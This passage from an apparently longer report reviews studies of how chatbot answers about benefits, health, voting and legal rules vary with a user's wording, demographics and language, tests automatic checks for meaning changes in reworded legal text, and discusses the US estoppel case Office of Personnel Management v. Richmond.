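*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating the experiment. It used 50 questions per subject, added a second collection of conversations and recorded the models' answers. Where groups differed significantly on benefits, the gap in the share of "Yes" answers between the two groups furthest apart averaged 2.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 4.9 points, or about 2.5 questions in 50. But the share of "Yes" answers on a subject could differ by as much as 50 points between one conversation and another.

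The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the answers better than the user's group did. The models were more likely to find people eligible for benefits after conversations about job hunting or writing emails, and less likely after conversations about luxuries or immigration policy. Perhaps they treat an interest in luxury travel as a sign of wealth, even though the question is supposed to specify the person's circumstances. Topics also vary between groups, with younger people more likely to discuss job hunting. But controlling for topic reduced the influence of group characteristics by only about 14%, so topic doesn't explain most of the group differences. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only on political questions.

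Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found the opposite of the Oxford result for one group. After real conversations, non-binary people were told they were eligible for benefits 2.3 points more often than men. When the user stated their gender outright, the gap grew to 7.3 points. Names alone made no significant difference. But the team used only five conversations for each group, so one unusual topic could have changed the result.

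*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) covers legal questions but not benefits, and includes a more recent commercial model, GPT-5.2.

| Test | Models | Benefits, after a real conversation | Legal questions, after a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, Qwen3 32B | Women and non-binary people less likely than men to hear "eligible" | Direction depends on the model |
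| Neplenbroek and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3.6 27B | Largest gap between groups 4.9 points | Largest gap 1.3 points |
| Weeber and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-4o mini | Non-binary people more likely than men to hear "eligible" | No significant gap by gender or ethnicity |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B, GPT-5.2 | Not tested | Mostly close to parity between Black and White people |

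Tonneau and colleagues also rewrote the questions themselves in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. This tests the first condition on A(r, x, s) more directly, because the style of the question changes and nothing comes before it. OLMo 2, an open research model, never identified the writers as Black, yet its answers to dialect and standard English differed more than those of the other two models. A model can therefore treat people differently because of their wording without inferring who they are. Across health, salary and legal questions, the direction of the racial gap depended on whether the team signalled race by name, dialect, conversation or explicit statement. An auditor who used only one of these signals would have got the direction wrong about a third of the time.

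This evidence suggests that irrelevant text can change an answer about eligibility, sometimes by a lot. It does not show that chatbots deny benefits to women, because the direction of the effect changes from one test to the next. GDS's advice to clear a chat before changing the subject makes sense because it removes irrelevant text, but most users will not follow it, so a government could have its software start afresh with each new topic.

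### Less expert wording, less information

Real answers run to several sentences, so two accurate answers can differ in how much they contain, and one may leave out a condition that the other includes. This can't happen when a model can reply only "Yes" or "No". According to a summary by Neplenbroek and colleagues, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found in 2024 that models gave fewer factual answers after reading a short biography of a user with weaker English, less education or an origin outside the United States.

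Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, looked for such differences in health information. They wrote 60 low-risk questions on subjects such as vaccination and cancer screening, each in eight versions that varied the language (English or Chinese), the register (formal or colloquial) and the signs of health literacy (high or low). In the expert version of one question, the asker wants to know a vaccine's "mechanism of immune protection", and in the plainest version, how the "shot" helps "protect the body". Combining every version with three possible openings and three framings (neutral, citing an authority, or acknowledging that the model is not a doctor) gave 4,320 prompts.

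An LLM judge compared each answer with a checklist for that question and scored the loss of useful information from 1 (nothing lost) to 5 (nothing useful left). On a sample of 230 answers, its scores matched those of human markers exactly 82% of the time and were never more than a point away. Two medically trained researchers also checked this sample for factual errors and found none, so the true error rate is probably below about 1.3%.

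Even so, people who wrote less expertly got less. Their answers scored 0.117 points worse on average for lost information, 0.099 worse for completeness and 0.078 worse for practical next steps. Xu and colleagues call this pattern differential information dilution. They also report it for each model with a Differential Treatment Index, which for literacy is a simple subtraction:

DTI = score after low-literacy wording − score after high-literacy wording

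The index was positive for all five models, between 0.08 and 0.15, when both questions were in formal English. A colloquial tone made almost no difference to how much information was lost, so the question's vocabulary and structure mattered more.

The average gap of 0.117 on a five-point scale is small, but it combines many unchanged answers with some that were clearly worse. Depending on the model, the less expert wording got an answer at least one point worse in 17% to 26% of matched pairs, and at least two points worse in 1% to 3%. It must also have got the better answer fairly often, because GPT-5.4's average gap would have been nearly twice as large if the less expert wording had never done better. Rewording a question seems to make some answers more complete and others less complete, but on average it puts people who lack the technical terms at a disadvantage.

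Some omissions matter more than others. When someone asked in less expert words about caffeine in pregnancy, GPT-5.4 left out the enzyme that explains why a fetus clears caffeine slowly, but the asker could still act sensibly without it. When someone asked how to choose foods with a low glycaemic index (a measure of how fast food raises blood sugar), it left out the cut-off of 55, which a shopper needs. An answer on winter fuel payments that mentioned an income limit but not the £35,000 figure would have a similar problem.

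Part of the effect may come from how the questions are worded. Someone who asks about a "mechanism" is requesting technical detail that someone who asks how a vaccine helps may not want. The plainest English version of a question about an anxiety questionnaire leaves out the questionnaire's name, so a model has to guess which one the person means. Two of the researchers approved every version as medically equivalent, but a model that gives a vaguer answer to a vaguer question isn't necessarily judging the person. The person still gets a vaguer answer either way, and a pensioner who writes "my heating payment" because she has forgotten the official name still needs the whole rule.

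### A prompt against dilution

Xu and colleagues worked with medical experts on a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. Under this prompt, the way users express themselves should affect only the language of the reply, "not the substantive quality of medical information". The model should also give a direct answer, relevant thresholds and timelines, warning signs and specific next steps, and it must not use empty reassurance or stock disclaimers.

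| Model | Average loss of information (1 to 5) | Extra loss after low-literacy wording | Change in average with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.30 | +0.16 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.32 | +0.15 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.25 | +0.09 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.16 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.95 | +0.10 | −0.06 |

The prompt reduced the loss by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen, did little for GPT-5.4 and slightly increased the loss for DeepSeek. With the prompt, one DeepSeek answer about osteoporosis added structured next steps but left out the bone-density threshold for diagnosis. A department would have to test such a prompt on its own model and repeat the test after every upgrade.

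The last column covers all askers together. Xu and colleagues don't report whether the gap between expert and less expert wording narrowed, and a prompt that improved everyone's answers equally would not change it. Someone who writes plainly could still benefit more from better answers overall than from equal treatment. The difference between Llama and DeepSeek is almost seven times the average effect of literacy, so she would do better with DeepSeek's answer to a plain question than with Llama's answer to an expert one.

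All of this evidence is medical, so it applies to public rules only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because both kinds of answer depend on thresholds, deadlines and exceptions, which are easy to drop without making a sentence false. But MIRA's models answered with no special instructions at first, whereas GOV.UK Chat receives official pages and must stick to them. That could narrow the gap, but it might not help if plain wording led the search to less useful pages. Someone would have to run the same matched test on tax and benefits questions to find out.

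### Why accuracy tests miss this

Checking whether each statement is true won't catch a diluted answer, because every statement in it is true. GDS's faithfulness score misses dilution too. A checklist of required facts works better, but it will reveal a gap between the answers given to expert and less expert askers only if the tester reports the two groups' scores separately.

User feedback won't reveal the omission either, because the shopper who is never told about the cut-off of 55 has no reason to complain about an answer that was polite, fluent and correct. The omission shows up only when someone compares two answers to the same question.

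### English and Spanish answers about voting

There is evidence that the accuracy of answers about public rules varies with the language of the question. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six chatbots in June 2026 on how to vote in ten American states. They asked 15 practical questions per state in both English and Spanish, with web search switched on, and compared the replies with answers they had compiled from official sources. They found that 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish answers.

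Nearly two thirds of this gap came from answers that were correct but incomplete or unclear. They left out deadlines, for instance, or the provisional ballot that a voter without the required identification can cast. The share of outdated or false answers also rose, from 12% to 18%. Literal translation led some answers to confuse polling places with county election offices. The chatbots did particularly poorly in Spanish on the simple question of whether people can vote by mail. Only 42% of those answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points below the English figure.

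The team asked each question once, so chance affects the results for single models. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, a difference of 11 answers out of 150, which could be partly chance. Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The overall gap is almost certainly real, because all six models declined and the team collected 900 answers in each language. The ten states are not typical, because the researchers chose them partly for recent changes and disputes over election rules.

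The gap had already appeared in a test before the 2024 election, in which more than half of the Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones (Fortune, 2024). That test used a different standard, so the figures don't show how much chatbots have improved. The cause of the gap is unsettled. According to ISD, de la Fuente named the smaller number of Spanish sources as one possible reason, but the models cited much the same mix of sources in both languages. Answers without citations were especially poor, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were complete. Some of the gap may therefore come from models answering in Spanish without looking anything up, which a government could prevent in its own chatbot by requiring a search.

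MIRA reports the opposite effect for language. Four of its five models gave fuller answers in Chinese than in English, and only Llama did worse. Asking in a language other than English probably doesn't make answers worse in general. American election rules exist mainly in English, while Chinese medical bodies publish their own guidance, so the supply of official text may matter more than the language of the question. If so, Welsh speakers should get better answers where a department publishes full guidance in Welsh than where it doesn't, but this needs testing.

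The election study also suggests that an answer can depend on what the voter already knows. Utah asks for four identification digits on a postal ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine mentioned the check. A voter who already knew about the rule would probably learn that her ballot could count without the digits, while one who didn't might think that forgetting them had invalidated her ballot.

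### When a shorter answer helps

A person who writes simply may want a simple answer, and long lists of conditions may put readers off. Cauble's readers did better without an exception when it did not apply to the taxpayer in the story, and the one-line reply on winter fuel payments was close to faithful for a woman with no partner and no benefits. Nobody has shown that the people in MIRA's low-literacy group would have understood the fuller answers. Xu and colleagues did not test comprehension, and they describe dilution as a difference in information, not as proof of harm.

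This defence doesn't fit the Spanish answers, which were about as long as the English ones or longer, yet their readers still missed the deadline. It also confuses using plain words with leaving out substance. "If your total taxable income is over £35,000, you have to pay all of it back" is easy to read and keeps the threshold. MIRA's scoring didn't penalise plain words, only missing substance.

A shorter answer helps if it leaves out only what does not apply to the person, given facts she has stated. It is dilution if the system leaves out a condition because of her vocabulary, her spelling or the language she writes in, since none of these is evidence of whether she has savings interest. De la Fuente and colleagues used a practical version of this test, marking a correct answer as incomplete if a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. By that standard,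 leaving the enzyme out of the caffeine answer would be harmless, but leaving out an income threshold would not.

An experiment could settle many of the remaining cases. Researchers could recruit people who find official letters hard to read, then give half of them a short answer about the winter fuel charge and the other half a plain answer that includes every relevant condition. They would then ask each person whether HMRC will take the payment back in several cases, including one with a £33,000 pension and £3,000 of interest. If the first group decided correctly as often as the second, the short answer would be adequate. If the first group was quicker and happier but more often wrong, the short answer would be dilution. The experiment would not settle whether a public authority may lawfully give one person a better answer than another.

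## Testing whether a reworded legal text still says the same

A department that rewords its rules for thousands of people cannot have a lawyer read every version, so it needs an automatic check that the meaning hasn't changed. *LEXFLIP* (Baral, 2026) tested 13 such checks on sentences that had kept almost all their words but changed in legal meaning.

The LexFlip set contains 373 French sentences from two Quebec statutes, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code. Baral made one small edit to each. Just over half of the edits changed *doit* ("must") to *peut* ("may") or the reverse, which can turn a driver's duty to hand over a permit into a choice. Other edits removed a "not", multiplied an amount by ten, turned "all" into "some" or "before" into "after", or swapped the insurer and the insured. The edited sentences kept 93% of their words on average. A grammar filter removed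 any that read badly, because bad French would have revealed the edit.

Developers of earlier checks relied on two easier tests. A check had to give identical sentences the top score and unrelated ones the bottom score. A program that only counts shared words can pass both tests, even though its score would barely change if "must" became "may".

### What the measures compare

Embedding similarity works like GOV.UK Chat's search. It compares the lists of numbers that a model produces for the two sentences. BERTScore instead gives each word a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, pairs each word with its closest match in the other text and averages the similarity of the pairs. Words used in similar contexts, such as "must" and "may", which both stand between a subject and a verb, tend to get similar numbers.

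An entailment test estimates the probability that one text follows logically from another. Baral ran it in both directions and kept the lower probability. If the reworded text doesn't follow from the original, it has probably added something. If the original doesn't follow from the reworded text, something has probably gone missing. Both directions are necessary because a text that changes "must" to "may" can still follow from the original, since someone who must do a thing is normally also allowed to do it. Only the reverse test shows that the duty has disappeared.

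The raw scores are hard to compare, since some measures give even unrelated sentences about 0.3. Baral therefore calculated how much of its own range each measure uses on the edit:

margin = (score for identical pair − score for edited pair) ÷ (score for identical pair − score for unrelated pair)

The margin is 0 when the edited sentence scores the same as an unchanged one, and 1 when it scores the same as an unrelated one. For two-way entailment, the margin is (0.784 − 0.265) ÷ (0.784 − 0.010) = 0.67. For one version of BERTScore, it is (1 − 0.982) ÷ (1 − 0.193) = 0.02.

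| Measure | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| LLM judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Share of words in common | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| Embedding similarity (best of four) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore (worst of three) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 |

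All seven embedding and BERTScore measures did worse than counting shared words. They ranked every unedited sentence above its edited version, so a department could in theory catch every edit by rejecting anything below a cutoff such as 0.995, but it would also reject nearly every accurate rewording. For example, ACCA's accurate paraphrase of the winter fuel threshold would almost certainly score lower than the GOV.UK sentence with "total income" changed to "pension".

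Entailment did much better, but was not reliable enough to judge a single text. It failed to score the original above the edited version for about 25 of the 373 sentences. Even when the two sentences were identical, the probability it gave that one followed from the other was only 78% on average, and it reached 99% for just 1.3% of them. Under the older tests, developers would have discarded the only kind of measure that reacted strongly to the edits.

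Its lead may also come partly from the choice of edits. Developers train entailment models largely on examples with negation, opposites and words like "all" and "some", and LexFlip contains the same kinds of edit. Baral acknowledges this, and also that no lawyers rated the edits. The missing ratings matter little for "must" and "may", where the change in the law is obvious.

Across all 13 checks, removing a "not" produced an average margin of 0.33, but swapping the insurer and the insured produced only 0.035, so the swap was harder to detect. It is also among the most serious errors an insurance rule can contain, because it changes who owes money to whom. The average includes many similarity measures, so it doesn't show how well entailment alone would have detected the swap, and only 14 sentences had this edit.

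### Why reversed clauses got 6.69 out of ten

The LLM judge in this test, a chat model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored each pair of sentences five times. On average, it gave identical sentences 10.00 out of 10, edited sentences 6.69, and unrelated sentences 1.06.

The marking scheme caused much of the problem. The judge had to take off one point for each legal error, so a clause whose only error was "may" in place of "must" would have scored nine if the scheme were applied literally. Baral then tested the same model with different instructions. The margin was 0.42 with a prompt that followed the scheme closely. It rose to 0.69, slightly above the entailment test, with a short instruction that left out the list of error types. Running the same prompt again changed the margin by only 0.002, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

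The direction of the edit affected the judge's scores under every set of instructions. The average was 4.72 when a duty became a choice and 8.02 when a choice became a duty. The judge apparently scored how serious the change looked, not whether the law was still the same. A judge of this kind might well pass a leaflet that told pensioners they "must" opt out of the winter fuel payment when in fact they may, which could lead people on low incomes to give up money they were entitled to keep.

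### Five law students and 297 insurance clauses

The marking scheme came from *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people judge simplified legal text. GPT-4 Turbo simplified 297 difficult passages from Quebec's standard home and car insurance forms, and five law students at Université Laval rated each result from 1 to 10. The ratings form a dataset called FrJUDGE, and the team trained a small model, also called JUDGEBERT, to predict them.

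The students rated legal meaning, which the team defined as how well a text "conveys the legal details and exceptions and does not misrepresent the law". This is stricter than ordinary meaning. "Automobile" and "vehicle" mean nearly the same thing in conversation, but under Quebec law a bicycle is a vehicle and not an automobile, so swapping the words could change what a policy covers.

Each student first put the simplified text into one of three bands: accurate (7 to 10), imprecise (2 to 6) or plainly wrong (1). The student then subtracted a point from the top score in that band for each invention, omission, confusion or inconsistent use of a term. A score of 10 meant only that the text "tends to" preserve the legal meaning, because most students were reluctant to call two texts equivalent.

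The five students agreed on the exact score only 26% of the time. Baral later recovered the individual ratings and found that three students averaged 7.61 and the other two 4.34. For 63% of the clauses, the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart. Much of this was probably a difference in strictness, since each student's ratings had a correlation of about 0.60 with the average of the other four. They often ranked the clauses in a similar order but disagreed about how good a text had to be to count as acceptable.

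Beauchemin and colleagues averaged the five ratings into a final score, which can hide such a split. If three students gave a clause 9 and two gave it 1, the average would be 5.8, in the "imprecise" band, although no student had rated it imprecise. The students also saw each passage without the rest of the contract, which a lawyer would normally read, and some may have assumed that the missing details were elsewhere.

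Since omission was the most common error and each error cost a point, shorter texts tended to get lower ratings. Baral compared several measures with the students' average ratings:

| Measure | Correlation with the students' average | Margin on LexFlip |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.755 | 0.370 |
| Difference in length | 0.641 | 0.011 |
| Best BERTScore measure | 0.482 | 0.035 |
| Best embedding measure | 0.409 | 0.039 |
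| Two-way entailment | 0.395 | 0.670 |

How much shorter the text had become predicted the students' ratings better than any similarity or entailment measure, so a department that picked its check by agreement with those ratings would choose length over entailment. But a length check can't detect a change from "must" to "may". Tuning a chatbot to score well on it would make the answers longer, but not necessarily right.

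JUDGEBERT had a correlation of 0.74 with the students' ratings. After the team added identical and unrelated pairs to the data, JUDGEBERT passed both of the older tests and its correlation rose to 0.97. Those pairs are easy, though, and BERTScore's correlation also rose on the enlarged data, from 0.46 to 0.94. Baral's published results don't include JUDGEBERT, so we don't know how it would score a reversed clause.

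The ratings cast doubt on treating a simplified text as either correct or incorrect. Two legally trained people may reasonably disagree about whether a detail missing from a clause matters if they have different readers in mind. They would probably agree more often on narrower questions, such as whether the new text still requires the insured to report a claim or still gives the same limit on cover. So before testing, a department needs to list the commitments that each text must preserve. An average mark out of ten is a poor substitute for this list, because a clause that has lost three trivial details can score lower than one that has lost the word "not".

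### The reverse test

A good check must also accept rewording that keeps the meaning. LexFlip doesn't test this because every edit in the set changes the legal meaning, so a measure that flagged every edit would score very well on it.

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o alter summaries of long documents in seven ways that should not make them any less accurate, such as using synonyms, simplifying sentences or turning a statement into an equivalent one with a negative. They then compared the summaries' scores on six automatic measures of factual consistency before and after the changes. One of their three document collections consists of judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

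Several measures were least stable on the legal texts. AlignScore, trained partly on entailment, dropped sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased a legal summary, shortened it or reworded it with negatives. Scores from two measures built directly on entailment changed less, but shortening and rewording with negatives still affected them. Scores from MiniCheck, which checks facts sentence by sentence, hardly changed except on negatives. "You keep the payment unless your income is over £35,000" and "You do not lose the payment if your income is £35,000 or less" express the same commitment, so a checker that scored them very differently would raise a false alarm.

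These were summaries of long English documents, so the results don't carry over directly to single French clauses. GPT-4o may also have sometimes changed the meaning. Mujahid and colleagues checked for this, but with another entailment model, which could share the weaknesses under test. There is no experiment that makes both harmless and harmful edits to the same legal sentences, so we don't know how many sound texts an entailment test would reject for each bad one it caught.

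### One changed word inside a rewritten passage

LexFlip changes only one word, which makes the change as easy as possible to find, but a chatbot usually rewords the whole passage. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, used a method called the Semantic Audit to test whether LLM judges still notice a changed word when the text around it is also reworded. The judging took place on 24 and 25 November 2026.

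Kaliutau took 80 short English passages from a public dataset of text written by language models and changed one commitment in each. In one, "roughly 1.5 percent water" became "exactly 1.5 percent". Forty of the edits changed how possible or necessary something was, 29 changed a frequency or quantity word such as "some" or "often", and 11 changed the precision of a figure. Each edited passage had a bare version, with only the edit, and a rewritten version, in which the model Gemma 4 31B copied the altered sentence exactly and reworded everything else.

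Four models judged whether a candidate text preserved the meaning of the original passage. Neither rewritten version did, so approving either was a mistake. The models also judged a harmless candidate that only added a heading and another that directly contradicted the original. In a third round, they judged the rewritten versions again, using a checklist to compare every factual claim, qualification, negation, and statement of possibility, necessity, frequency, scope or cause.

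| Judge | Wrongly approved, bare edit | Wrongly approved, rewritten | Wrongly approved, rewritten with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with a usable verdict in both rounds, rewriting raised the share of false approvals by 23 (GLM) to 60 (DeepSeek) percentage points. No judge approved a bare edit and then rejected its rewritten version. The checklist cut false approvals by 24 to 76 points.

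In some cases the judge identified the change but still approved the text. One passage said that people "often" mistake familiarity for understanding, and the edit changed "often" to "always". DeepSeek rejected the edit on its own because it altered the meaning. It approved the rewritten version, calling the difference a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", but rejected the same text when given the checklist.

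A detailed checklist helped here even though a detailed marking scheme hurt in LexFlip, because the two treated errors differently. The marking scheme deducted one point for an error, whereas under the checklist any changed commitment was reason to reject the text, however well the rest matched.

The experiment is limited because none of the passages was legal, one model wrote all the rewrites, and each judge gave only one verdict per text. Only three of the eight comparisons met the standards Kaliutau set in advance, mostly because too many verdicts were missing or unusable. Those gaps are unlikely to have changed the direction of the results, which stayed the same however the missing verdicts were filled in.

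A review of 24 rewritten passages found that the rewriting may have changed the meaning of 20 of them beyond the planted change. This makes the false approvals look worse, since the judges had more reasons to reject those texts yet approved them more often. But it also makes the checklist's success harder to interpret, because a judge may have rejected a text for one of the other changes and missed the planted one.

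Most importantly, the judges never saw a complete rewording that was sound. The harmless candidate added only a heading, so a judge that rejected every reworded passage would have looked perfect. GLM showed slight signs of being too strict, accepting 69 of 77 harmless headings with the checklist, compared with 71 of 74 when it judged the bare edits. Rejecting sound answers can also harm people if they then get no answer or a page they can't follow.

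### From "may" to "is"

Language models also make such changes on their own. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then used another model to judge whether each result sounded more or less certain than the original. On average, certainty changed in 30% to 49% of rewordings, depending on the model. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

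Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one rewording and 40% after five. Official rules are often reworded several times too, from statute to guidance to a chatbot's answer, and perhaps then into another language. But people write some of these versions, so certainty could rise less or more than it did when one model did all the rewording.

Having the software always pick the most probable word makes answers more consistent, but it also made changes in certainty more common for every model, and most of the additional changes increased the certainty. An operator who chose this setting for consistency might give everyone the same overconfident answer.

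Asking the models to preserve certainty, along with two other instructions, reduced the share of scientific paraphrases that changed in certainty only from 51% to 40%. The models now raised and lowered certainty about equally often, so the average level barely changed even though two in five paraphrases were still wrong. People often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. Agreement among 129 participants was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, although the judging model matched the group's average view better than a typical participant did.

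In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) found a larger effect in medical notes rewritten for patients. Their benchmark marks 9,184 places in 1,200 documents where a doctor expressed a degree of certainty about a condition, with terms such as "no evidence of", "possible" and "unclear". When three models rewrote the notes in plain language, they left out more than half of these conditions. Of the conditions they kept, they preserved the level of certainty for only 34% to 39% and stated 43% to 45% as definite. Warning the models against turning uncertain statements into definite ones raised the share with preserved certainty to between 43% and 48%.

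Some of this loss may come from the scoring. The benchmark recognises certainty by looking for set phrases, and its list for absent conditions has only nine entries. If the scoring used the same list, "the scan did not show pneumonia" might count as a failure, because it contains none of the nine phrases. Such wordings are common in plain language, so the true figures are probably better. BERTScore still doesn't help find the real failures. It gave every set of rewritten notes between 82% and 86%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the warning improved the preservation of certainty by ten percentage points but BERTScore by less than two.

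Simplification can also remove any sign that a fuller answer exists. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models to define words with several meanings, such as "bat". They counted a definition as complete if it gave every meaning or warned that there were others. Between 69% and 84% of ordinary definitions passed, but only 22% to 44% of those in simple language and at most 16% of those for a five-year-old. Reminding the models that words can have more than one meaning reversed much of the drop. These were mostly small models that newer ones have replaced, but the problem is familiar from tax, where "total income" has both a legal and an everyday meaning.

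Direct evidence on legal text is thinner. Kaliutau cites *Epistemic Erosion*, a 2026 paper by Nnamdi and colleagues, as showing that models shift certainty when they summarise or rewrite clinical, legal and scientific text. The medical results can't be assumed to apply to law, because legal "may" has two uses. It expresses doubt in "you may owe tax" but gives HMRC a power in "HMRC may charge a penalty". A model could handle one use well and the other badly, and a check for lost certainty might miss errors in the second entirely. The risk is clearest where the official text is hedged for good reason. For example, Emma told permanent residents that a trip of less than a year "usually" does not affect their status. A rewording that dropped "usually" would give them a guarantee that isn't in the law.

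### Sorting texts for a human reviewer

Baral concludes that such measures should be used to rank clauses for human review, not to decide whether a clause is safe to publish. A large drop in length is easy to check and suggests that something may be missing. Two-way entailment is the best-supported automatic test for reversed duties and amounts, and an LLM judge with a checklist can identify the commitment that changed. Embedding similarity and BERTScore can show that a text is on the wrong subject, but a high score is not evidence that the rule is unchanged.

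Suppose a department has 1,000 reworded texts, of which 50 are wrong. A check flags 45 of the 50, along with a fifth of the sound ones. Staff then have to read 235 texts instead of 1,000 to find nine tenths of the errors. The other 765 texts still contain five errors, and the check doesn't show where they are. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured the rate of false alarms on legal text. GLM wrongly approved none of 77 altered passages when it judged them with the checklist, but its true failure rate could still be almost 4%.

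Answers tailored to one person are harder to check than leaflets. "You keep your payment" is true for Stan, whose income is £14,500, but it doesn't follow from the GOV.UK page alone, so an entailment test would treat it as an addition unless the checker supplies his income along with the page. A test for omissions would fail a one-line reply to a pensioner without a partner for leaving out parts of the page that don't apply to her. Someone must first decide which commitments matter to her, and no similarity score can do that. Splitting the answer into atomic claims, as CitizenQuery-UK does, makes the comparison tidier, but someone still has to make that decision.

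Two-way entailment is better suited to testing consistency. If two people have the same legally relevant facts but write in different styles, the answers they receive should each follow from the other, and this can be tested without specifying which conditions matter. Two answers with the same mistake would still pass.

Kaliutau suggests showing reviewers the original wording next to the changed sentence. A reviewer who reads only the finished answer has the same difficulty the judges had with the rewritten passages, because they can't tell from a fluent paragraph that one of its words used to be "often".

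## Wrong advice from an American agency: Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond

Some wrong answers will get past any check, and people will act on them. In the United States, those people usually bear the loss, even if they asked the right question and the answer was official. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), in which a personnel specialist gave a retired Navy employee an out-of-date form.

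### The welder who drove a school bus

Charles Richmond was a welder at a Navy works centre in San Diego. He retired in 1981 because of poor eyesight, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles federal employees' pensions, approved a disability annuity for him. He then took a part-time job driving a school bus.

He would lose the annuity if he earned at least 80% of the current pay for his old job. Originally this rule applied only if he earned that much two years in a row, but in 1982 Congress changed the test to any single year.

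From 1982 to 1985 Richmond earned an average of $12,494 a year, which was under the limit. In 1986 he had a chance to work overtime, so he asked a specialist in the Navy's civilian personnel office how much he could earn. The specialist described the old two-year test and gave him a copy of an OPM form that contained it. The form had been correct when OPM published it in 1981. Richmond asked the Navy again in January 1987 and got the same wrong answer.

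Richmond earned $19,936 in 1986, so OPM stopped his annuity for the second half of 1987, which cost him $3,993. His 1986 earnings were about $7,400 above his earlier average, so he still came out ahead before tax. But more than half of the extra money only replaced an annuity that he could have kept by driving less.

Richmond argued estoppel, a doctrine that stops a party from going back on a statement that someone else reasonably relied on. The board that hears federal employees' appeals rejected his claim, noting that the advice came from the Navy, not OPM. A divided appeals court then ruled in his favour and called giving him an obsolete form "affirmative misconduct". The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two.

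### The majority and its critics

Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion rests on the Appropriations Clause of the Constitution, which allows money to leave the Treasury only under a law passed by Congress. Congress had set aside money for annuities "as provided by" the statute, and the statute denied Richmond an annuity for those six months, so no court could order the payment, however unfair the result.

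Kennedy worried that officials who disliked a new limit on benefits could tell people that it did not apply, and estoppel would then give their advice the force of law. He acknowledged that officials could also use bad advice to deprive people of benefits that Congress wanted them to have. He answered that Congress could compensate those people, as it had for some servicemen who joined the wrong retirement plan on official advice. Congress had also allowed people to sue the government for many wrongs by its employees, but had excluded misrepresentation.

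He also argued, on practical grounds, that if agencies had to pay for their mistakes, they would give less advice, and people who could not afford a lawyer would suffer most. This is a serious concern for chatbots too, since an agency liable for every answer might well switch its chatbot off. But the majority had in mind hundreds of thousands of employees whom nobody can supervise perfectly. A chatbot is a single system that its operator can test and correct, so it is fairer to make the operator pay for its errors. The operator could also owe much more, because one system can mislead far more people than one personnel specialist.

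Justice John Paul Stevens voted against Richmond but called the constitutional argument "nothing but a red herring". In his view, Congress had already appropriated money for the annuities, and the only dispute was about the rules for paying it out. He felt bound by an earlier case but thought the court would have decided differently if a totally disabled man had permanently lost his whole pension by following official advice.

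Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, would have awarded Richmond the money. He argued that Congress expects officials to carry out its laws fairly, and that courts often read exceptions into statutes that look strict for this reason. In *Moser v. United States* (1951), for example, the State Department had wrongly told a foreign national that claiming exemption from military service would not prevent him from becoming a citizen. Under the statute it did, but the court still let him apply. Marshall also pointed out that the court had left the possibility of estoppel open for almost 30 years without any noticeable drain on public funds.

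Kennedy's reliance on Congress is less convincing for generated answers. Everyone who received OPM's old form read the same mistake, so Congress could have identified the group and passed a law for them. A chatbot might give a false answer to one person in twenty, and nobody would know which people unless the operator kept the conversations and searched them.

### Three earlier cases

Stevens felt bound by *Federal Crop Ins. Corporation v. Merrill*, which the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four in 1947. Farmers in Idaho had applied to a government corporation to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told its local agents that 400 of those acres were reseeded, meaning they had already been sown with winter wheat. The agents assured them that the whole crop was insurable, but a regulation published less than seven weeks earlier excluded reseeded wheat. Drought destroyed most of the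 crop, and the corporation refused to pay.

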